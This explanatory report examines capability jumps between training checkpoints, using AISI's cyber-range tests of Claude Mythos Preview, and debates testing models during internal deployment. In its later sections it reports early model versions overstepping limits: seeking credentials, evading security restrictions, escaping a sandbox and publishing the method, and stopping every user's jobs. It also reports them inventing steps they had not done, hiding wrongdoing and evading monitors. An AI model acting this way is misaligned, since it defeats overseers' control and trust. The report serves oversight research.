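# Capability jumps between checkpoints of the same AI model, and how to time evaluations

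## What a checkpoint is and how it differs from a release

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights at one point in its training. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training changes these numbers bit by bit. A release is when a developer gives people outside the company access to a model, whether all customers or a few selected partners. A developer may save many checkpoints during one training run and release only one or two.

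The difference matters most for safety testing. Developers, governments and independent researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and publish the scores under the model's name. But each test runs on one checkpoint. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, had done better than the one it tested first.

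### How training produces checkpoints

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would get a slightly higher probability. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Commercial developers disclose little about this stage, but the research institute Ai2 publishes nearly everything. Its paper *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining in three steps: 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and similar material, then 100 billion tokens of harder mathematics, code and reading comprehension, then about 50 billion tokens with many very long documents. Ai2 released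 a checkpoint from the end of each step.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a command line. Ai2 starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. It then uses direct preference optimization, where the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one, and finishes with reinforcement learning. A developer can save the weights after any of these steps. It can also branch, which means training different versions from the same weights. From the Olmo 3 base, Ai2 made a Think version that reasons at length, an Instruct version for quick chat, and an RL-Zero version for studying reinforcement learning directly on a base model. Anthropic also branches to make a "helpful only" version without any safeguards, which it uses in some of its tests for catastrophic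 risks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities and safety tests.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program. A grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models at this stage learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Reinforcement learning has no natural end, so a developer can release a model and then resume training it. Ai2 did this after launching Olmo 3 in November 2025. It continued reinforcement learning on its larger Think model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1.

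Developers save checkpoints throughout training, partly so that a hardware failure doesn't force them to restart a months-long run from the beginning. Each checkpoint is a complete model, which makes it worth stealing. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it the same day, whether or not the developer considers training finished. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as Critical, and has tightened controls on who can access them.

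### One model from checkpoint to release

Claude Mythos Preview went through several stages before anyone outside Anthropic could use it as a product. Early signs during training suggested that it would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure, so for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review of a model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends) before letting staff use it widely. The review went well, and Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February 2026.

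From then on the model was in internal deployment, meaning that Anthropic's own staff and systems were using it. Early internal versions took a few actions that Anthropic thought serious enough to describe in the system card, and the company also found problems in its safety processes after it had begun using the model. Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so the company decided against a general release.

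Anthropic based most of its published results on a different version from the one that staff received in February. It calls its checkpoints "snapshots", and the scores in the system card come from the "final snapshot" unless the card notes otherwise. The final snapshot was the release candidate, meaning a late checkpoint that the developer may ship. Anthropic released the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, but only to partner organisations that maintain important software, under the name Project Glasswing.

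OpenAI set formal conditions on internal use of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. The model had to pass alignment evaluations that could block its deployment, and then go through a period of restricted use, before OpenAI made it broadly available to its staff as a coding agent. For both companies, the public first heard of the model well after it could first do something useful or harmful.

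### What "the same model" can mean

People who call two systems the same model may mean that the systems share a pretrained base, a training run, or a product name.

A shared base is the loosest of these senses of "the same model". It covers Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, as well as a base and anything a developer later builds on it. Models that share a base can still differ greatly in ability. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Ai2 reports scores of 43.4 for its 32-billion-parameter base and 96.1 for the Think model built on it. The gap is large, though only a rough measure, because Ai2 used separate test suites for base and finished models.

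Two checkpoints share a training run when the later one was made by training the earlier one further. The larger Olmo 3 Think and its 3.1 successor are related this way, as are the early and final snapshots of Mythos Preview. AISI uses "the same model" in this sense when it describes a jump between iterations.

The product name is the least reliable guide to the weights, because naming is a commercial decision and one name can cover several sets of weights. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, traces part of a public dispute to this problem. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They had a point, since some of the published benchmark scores came from an early internal checkpoint that was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received in April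 was much stronger. Epoch AI now labels the two "Early" and "April". METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, similarly lists "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Two products can also share a single set of weights. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that both have the same underlying weights. They differ in the systems around those weights. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that more than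 95% of Fable sessions involve no such handover, and in those sessions the two products perform effectively alike.

On tests of hacking skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers almost all the requests in these tests. When Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress. The same weights therefore gave three different results, each correct for the system that Anthropic had tested.

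Anthropic kept the arrangement for its next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as "sharing identical model weights". The card also notes that outside evaluators test different iterations of the model before release, for example with training against harmful answers, without it, or both. Two testers could therefore report on "Mythos 5.1" in good faith after testing different weights.

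### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, it usually consists of tasks, each with a defined input and a criterion for success, and a grader, often a program, that checks the outcome. The model attempts each task several times because it can pass on one run and fail on the next. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, gives the model a real bug report from a Python project and counts an attempt as a success only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the model has broken nothing else.

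A model's reported score depends on how the tester counts successes, even when the weights are fixed. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. For *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3, these are 98% and 42%. The first figure matters to an attacker, who needs to get in only once, while the second matters to a company that lets an agent handle its customers' refunds.

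Averaging over tasks also hides how much a model's success rate varies among tasks of similar length. METR has a model attempt each of more than a hundred software tasks six times and summarizes the results as a time horizon. To calculate it, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve relating that time to the model's probability of success, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. But on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

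Evaluation results also depend on the test conditions. Evaluating an agent always means testing the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Many models also have adjustable levels of reasoning effort. The news article *Behold Mythos!* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 on its index, it ran the model at maximum effort with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on.

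The token budget, the most text a model may read and write in one attempt, can matter as much as any of this. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its suite of narrow hacking tasks, and up to 100 million in its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack. With the 2.5 million token budget, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the suite's six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the same model also solved the sixth every time. AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare models over time, and because success rates without it are now too high to calculate a time horizon. It accepts that the resulting figures understate what the models can do.

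A properly stated result therefore needs several qualifications. For example, AISI estimates that in its own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite. The name of a model already on sale usually identifies the weights well enough, but a result for a model still in training must also specify the checkpoint.

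METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, including time to set up access, choose a scaffold and check the runs for cheating. The developer has no reason to stop training in the meantime, so a tester can easily publish a score for a checkpoint that the developer has already replaced. It is unclear how much anyone can infer from that score about the next checkpoint.

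## Two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and the newer one did better. Anthropic had already finished the stronger version when it launched the model in April, and AISI's first results came from an older one, but some press reports gave the impression that the model had improved after its release. The gap between the two checkpoints is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because AISI reported only ten attempts per network.

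### The simulated networks

AISI's main test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's internal network. The AI news site The Decoder reports in *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* that the range has about 20 machines spread over four subnets, or sections of the network. The full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance, which means finding out what machines and services are on the network, to taking control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

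The exercise begins after the attacker has got into the network. From there, the model must move from machine to machine. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, ranges of this kind contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused login details. The model must find these weaknesses and exploit them in the right order.

AISI built the range because its narrower tasks test one skill at a time. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for instance, the model breaks into a target system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts days or weeks.

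AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It includes ordinary office IT and operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It has far fewer steps than The Last Ones but proved harder for AI models.

In April, Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so AISI expected a larger budget to raise its score.

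Both networks are easier targets than many real ones. Nobody defends them, they lack common security tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access.

Later results suggest that this caution was right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, as The Decoder reported, but it failed every attempt at a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this range has stronger security controls and that its builders did not deliberately plant a route through it. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

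### The results in April and May

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. Across all ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The average of 22 steps combines three complete attempts with seven that fell well short. The complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. So when Mythos Preview failed, it got a little over halfway on average, not much further than Opus 4.6.

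Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the IT sections of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

On 13 May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint in a post mainly about how fast AI hacking ability is growing. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that large gains do not always require a new model release, and that "later iterations of the same model can also meaningfully change our estimates".

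| Model | The Last Ones: attempts completed | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | none |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | shown only on a chart | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | shown only on a chart | 3 of 10 |

If these rates were exact, the difference would matter a good deal to an attacker. Taking over the network would require 3.3 attempts on average with a 30% chance of success per attempt, and 1.7 with a 60% chance. Three attempts would produce at least one success 66% of the time with the earlier checkpoint and 94% with the newer one.

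### Which checkpoints AISI tested

AISI calls its original tests "pre-deployment", meaning before release. It received the newer checkpoint after publishing the April results, when Anthropic's Glasswing partners already had access to the model. This timing might suggest, but does not show, that Anthropic kept training the model after launch and then sent AISI an update.

Some of the coverage encouraged this reading. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) wrote for the broadcaster ARY News that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities", and stressed that only a month had passed since launch. The Decoder's headline, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, could also give the impression that Anthropic had released a new version.

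But AISI could receive a checkpoint long after Anthropic had made it. In the system card, published on launch day, 7 April, Anthropic wrote that an "early snapshot" had gone through outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic did not name the testers in that passage, but the results closely match AISI's. The early snapshot was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, it failed on a range with operational technology, and its performance was still rising at the token limit. Anthropic estimated that the corporate attack would take an expert more than 10 hours, compatible with AISI's estimate of 20. AISI's April results are therefore very likely for this early snapshot.

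Anthropic's own results came mostly from the final snapshot, so the company had at least two checkpoints by launch day. AISI had tested the older one.

The clearest evidence about the newer checkpoint comes from Epoch AI, which states that AISI later tested the "April" version, the one that Glasswing partners received at launch. The Decoder's article is more careful than its headline, noting that the checkpoint in AISI's new results had also gone to partners. Anthropic treated the results as belonging to the product it had launched. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), credited "Mythos Preview" with solving both ranges and mentioned no second version.

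AISI's two posts do not date the newer weights, so the timeline relies mainly on Epoch AI's account, though nothing in the other sources conflicts with it. The improvement happened during training, before 7 April, and the public learned of it in May, when AISI published the new results.

AISI wrote in July that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. It dated these jumps to April 2026, which fits this timeline. However, it did not distinguish between the two Mythos checkpoints.

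This also clarifies AISI's remark about jumps without new releases. Mythos Preview launched once, and AISI's estimate of it changed afterwards because AISI had gained access to a later checkpoint. The remark is correct, but it is not evidence that a model became more capable while people were using it.

For five weeks, Anthropic's partners had a stronger model than the one behind AISI's published score. The system card had the same problem. Anthropic wrote that the size of the model's improvement "is bounded by" its failure to complete the operational technology range. That was true of the early snapshot, but the version that partners received on the same day later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic did warn that the outside results were a lower bound on performance, but it gave the token limit as the reason and did not mention that the model had been trained further since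 the tests.

Other results in the system card also came from earlier versions. Outside testers gave an early snapshot an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the solution, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, found that earlier versions behaved more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when told to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting.

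The early snapshot also failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for running untrusted software. AISI's May post contains no new result for that kind of test. The final version got past the limit the early snapshot had reached on the industrial range, so it would be unwise to assume that the sandbox result still held.

The cause of the gain in hacking ability is unclear. Early versions had taken reckless actions inside Anthropic, such as searching for login details they were not supposed to have or trying to get around security restrictions. Anthropic then changed the training several times before the final version, and describes these changes as attempts to improve the model's behaviour. Other training was presumably going on at the same time, and nobody outside the company can separate the effects.

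### Whether chance could explain the gap

An AI agent that attempts the same task ten times may take a different route each time, and some routes fail. AISI could easily have seen two different scores if it had tested the same checkpoint twice. If just one attempt with each checkpoint had ended differently, the result on The Last Ones would have been 4 against 5.

One way to express the uncertainty is with a 95% confidence interval for each checkpoint's true success rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed if AISI could run thousands of them. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes out of 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. These intervals overlap a lot, but the two checkpoints can still differ, so it is better to test the difference directly.

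Fisher's exact test does this. Start by supposing that the two checkpoints are equally good. There were 20 attempts on The Last Ones and 9 of them succeeded. If the checkpoints are equally good, it is pure luck which 10 of the 20 attempts belong to the earlier checkpoint. The probability that exactly *k* of its 10 attempts are successes is then

C(9, *k*) × C(11, 10 − *k*) / C(20, 10),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 attempts from 20, and in 34,166 of them the earlier checkpoint gets three successes or fewer. That is 18.5%. A two-sided test also counts gaps of the same size in the other direction, which doubles the figure to 37%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this number, the p-value, is below 5%. The gap on The Last Ones is nowhere near that.

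Epoch AI lists every other model at 0 of 10 on the Cooling Tower range. If the earlier Mythos checkpoint also had ten attempts, there were three successes in 20 attempts, all with the newer checkpoint. The probability that all three would come from the newer checkpoint by chance is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or 10.5%. The two-sided p-value is 21%.

AISI reported Cooling Tower as unsolved in April, but the model might already have been able to complete it occasionally. A model with a one in ten chance of completing the range would still fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. The range's first completion might therefore reflect a rise in the model's success rate, from 10% to 30% for example, rather than an entirely new ability.

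The probability that the newer checkpoint is better depends on what we believed before the tests. If we considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for each checkpoint, the results imply a 90% probability that the newer one has the higher true success rate on The Last Ones, and a 95% probability on Cooling Tower. Anyone who already expected further training to help should be more confident than this. The p-value of 37% doesn't contradict these estimates, because it is not the probability that the checkpoints are equally good.

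The two ranges together give much stronger evidence of a difference between the checkpoints than either does alone. If we again assume that the checkpoints are equally good, and assign the successes on each range to them at random, the newer checkpoint gets nine or more of the twelve successes only 3.4% of the time. The two-sided p-value is 6.9%, just above the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

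We know much less about the size of the gap. On The Last Ones, the observed difference is 30 percentage points, but a standard 95% interval (Newcombe's method) runs from 12 points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to 60 points in favour of the newer one. The true gap is probably smaller than 30 points. The two checkpoints come from the same training run, so their abilities should be fairly similar, and luck may have exaggerated the difference. Striking results are also more likely to get attention.

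These calculations account only for luck in the attempts, and they assume that only the checkpoint changed between the tests. AISI used the same ranges and token limit, but did not state in its posts whether it also kept the same scaffold, or whether both checkpoints had the same training against harmful requests. A model that sometimes refuses to continue an attack will score lower than one that never refuses, even if both are able to finish it. A difference in training is hard to rule out, because developers sometimes give outside testers versions with different safety training.

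### Other evidence of a gain

When only completed attacks count, an attempt that stops at step 31 scores the same as one that stops at step 2. AISI therefore also plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used. On this chart, a better model may get further with the same number of tokens, or keep making progress after a weaker one has stalled.

AISI plots the newer checkpoint's result on this measure as a curve but doesn't state the average, which can be roughly estimated from the completion counts. The six complete attempts total 192 steps. If the other four got about as far as the earlier checkpoint's failed attempts, roughly 18 steps each, the average would be about 26, compared with 22 for the earlier checkpoint.

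The step counts are helpful, but ten attempts still do not provide hundreds of independent observations. An attempt that gets stuck at step 18 is mostly evidence that the model could not get past one particular obstacle. The shaded band around each curve runs from the worst attempt to the best, so it shows how much the attempts varied, not the margin of error for the average.

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint, and roughly matched that checkpoint on other hacking tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the earlier checkpoint was roughly level with GPT-5.5, the later training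 added something like four months of ordinary progress.

That estimate is rough because the intervals overlap and the two Mythos versions did not take all the same tests. For example, the index uses the early version's score on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, which tests defensive skills, and the April version's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The index also includes results from AISI's ranges, so it is not fully independent of those results. But much of the April version's lead comes from other tests, including ExploitBench and the similar ExploitGym, which makes it harder to believe that the newer checkpoint did better in AISI's ranges only by chance.

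AISI's narrow tasks are less helpful. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved the six longest tasks in its narrow suite on every attempt. Comparing this result with April's figure of 73% on expert-level challenges does not measure a change, because the April figure covers a different group of tasks and a token limit 20 times as high. Once a model solves every long task every time, these tasks also cannot show whether the next checkpoint is better.

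The evidence makes it likely that the newer checkpoint is better at attacking networks like these, but does not establish that it is better at attacking industrial equipment in particular. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower, so better skills with ordinary office networks might have been enough to get the newer one through. Both ranges were also undefended, so the results do not show how much either checkpoint would achieve against a company with a competent security team.

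Even if the completion rate on The Last Ones did double, the change in the model could have been small. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the attack ended at the first failure, the model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of its attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%. In real attempts, some steps are much harder than others and the model can often try again. But in any long chain of steps, improving reliability at each step by about two percentage points can double the number of attacks that succeed.

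## The view that testing should follow a model through training

AISI's April score for Mythos Preview came from a checkpoint that Anthropic had already improved on. Testers could avoid this by following the model through training and internal deployment instead of waiting for its release. Supporters of this approach point out that a release gives more people access to a model without adding to its abilities. Mythos Preview was as capable of attacking a company network on the day Anthropic saved those weights as it was on 7 April.

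### Why the danger starts before release

METR argued for this view in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Many developers' safety policies, and METR's own earlier work, concentrated on testing models before public release. METR compared this approach to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, which suit products that mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model, however, can endanger everyone else even while its developer is keeping it secret.

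The simplest danger is that someone steals the weights and gets all of the model's abilities without the classifiers and account checks that the developer puts around it. METR wrote that "even storing a powerful AI's weights could pose an unacceptable security threat". It also argued that training is harder to undo than release. A developer can end the risks from a model's use by withdrawing it from sale or stopping staff from using it, but if it stops training, the weights can still be stolen. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and not to develop models that their security and other safeguards couldn't handle.

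Anthropic has since acted on a similar concern. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Internal deployment adds other risks. Employees could misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about. The model might also pursue goals its developer never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. A test just before public release comes too late to guard against either risk. METR argued that developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still considered testing before release likely to be necessary, but not sufficient.

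Anthropic's staff have had better models than the public for much of 2026. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from METR to compare the models available to each group, day by day, from late February to late September. The average gap was about five points on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the estimate leaves out any earlier use by small teams.

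### What the 24-hour review found and missed

The best-documented example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release. With earlier models, staff could start using a checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time Anthropic first kept the model out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours and let only a small group test it.

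The group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. It replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's coding agents and watched how the new model responded. It also checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and the model refused. The group found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. However, it noticed that the model sometimes invented steps it hadn't carried out, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing.

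The review missed the worst problems. In one later test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandbox and contact the researcher. It did so, and then, unasked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and the model stopped all similar jobs for every user. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions. It admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them.

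Anthropic later explained why the review had missed so much. The automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, many of the worst behaviours were rare, and the short deadline led reviewers to focus on the most obvious failures. Because only a small group had access, the model was also tried on fewer kinds of work than in normal use.

This supports METR's claim that risk begins before release, but it also shows that a test before internal use can miss problems. Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only because it kept monitoring the model while staff were using it. The review was also mainly a check on how the model behaved, not a full measurement of what it could do.

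### How developers already test during training

Leading developers already follow models through training. Anthropic writes that "we evaluate multiple model snapshots" and bases its final judgment on both the release candidates and trends during training. It also uses these risk assessments to decide whether and how to continue training, a decision that a test at release could not inform.

In its tests for chemical and biological weapons risks, for example, Anthropic ran the automated tests on several checkpoints, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. Red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help, takes much longer. So do uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Anthropic therefore used one helpful-only version, made from an earlier checkpoint, for both. It then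 compared automated scores and concluded that this checkpoint was about as capable as the released model for these risks.

The method saves time, but it only works if the automated tests can detect differences between the two checkpoints. That is difficult with many of Anthropic's most objective tests, because Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on them.

Testing before release can also give a developer time to prepare. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. It released the model 16 days later. That gave OpenAI time to strengthen its security and monitoring, which it would not have had if it had tested the model only on launch day.

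### Outside assessment of internal models

A developer that tests its own checkpoints still decides what to look for and what to publish. METR has tried to provide an outside check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought (the text they produce while working through a problem). The companies also told METR how they used and monitored the models.

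METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have made one highly robust against security measures. Testing only public models would have been a poor way to assess this risk, because it depended heavily on what the internal agents could access and who was watching them.

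The companies had a lot of control over the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. It could also remove that information from the report. METR acknowledged that it depended on good relations with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It saw performance data for released and unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated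 research. Readers can't properly judge this disagreement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants outside testers to work inside the companies. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught a recent security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to do such work itself. In November, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying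 models during training, evaluations and internal deployment.

### What a 14-day wait allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

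Two weeks is much better than 24 hours for testing. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so an outside team could finish one if it had access and working software on the first day. Anthropic could also run its automated tests several times and investigate surprising results. Expert red-teaming and uplift trials would be harder to fit in, and Anthropic might still have to run them on an earlier checkpoint.

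Rare behaviour is a bigger problem. If a model does something in a fraction *r* of its sessions, a tester needs about 3/*r* independent sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In early versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found clear attempts to cover up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Even at one in a million, a tester would need about three million sessions. With 300,000, the chance of seeing at least one case would be 26%. Testers can improve the odds by creating situations that provoke the behaviour, but they have to know roughly what they are looking for.

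More computers let a tester run more sessions at once, but they do not make a long session shorter. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the LessWrong writer annawang argues that the minimum wait should grow as models become more capable, because their problems may take longer to appear. Examples include problems in very long tasks, models with lasting memory, and large groups of agents.

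The wording of Anthropic's commitment also leaves gaps. It rules out capabilities research for 14 days but allows other internal work and does not require any particular test. Several of the Mythos Preview incidents involved ordinary requests from staff, such as preparing a piece of code to share, so a ban on capabilities research alone would not necessarily have prevented them. Waiting does not protect the weights from theft either.

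If the 14-day wait begins only when the final version is ready, staff might already have spent weeks using an earlier one. annawang proposes a separate wait for every checkpoint in a model family that is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the exact weights. It could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended, though training could continue. Staff would always use a somewhat older checkpoint, and the auditor would know exactly which one.

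Critics who want AI development to slow down find 14 days far too short. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even six generations of models would add only 84 days. The forecaster Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

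### Cost, access and false alarms

The most practical objection is that a developer may save hundreds of checkpoints, and nobody can give each one a two-week evaluation. Delays also matter commercially. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz.

Developers can follow a model through training without fully evaluating every checkpoint. They can run quick automated tests often and use the results to decide when a slower one is worthwhile. Before post-training, they can also use the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It does not capture what reinforcement learning adds, so developers still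 need tests later in training.

Testing does not have to stop research either. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. That delay is too short for anyone hoping for a long slowdown, but it suggests that developers can make time for testing.

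Outside access is harder to arrange, because giving copies of unreleased weights to several testing organisations would create more places from which to steal them. Testers can avoid this risk by working on the developer's own systems, as Apollo will do at OpenAI, but they may still see less than employees do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. So far, each company has decided how much embedded testers can see.

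The last objection is that testing unfinished models will set off false alarms, because later training may remove a fault that looks frightening in an early checkpoint. Anthropic did report far better behaviour in the final Mythos Preview. But the early versions caused most of the trouble inside the company, so a warning about them would have been useful even if no customer ever received them.

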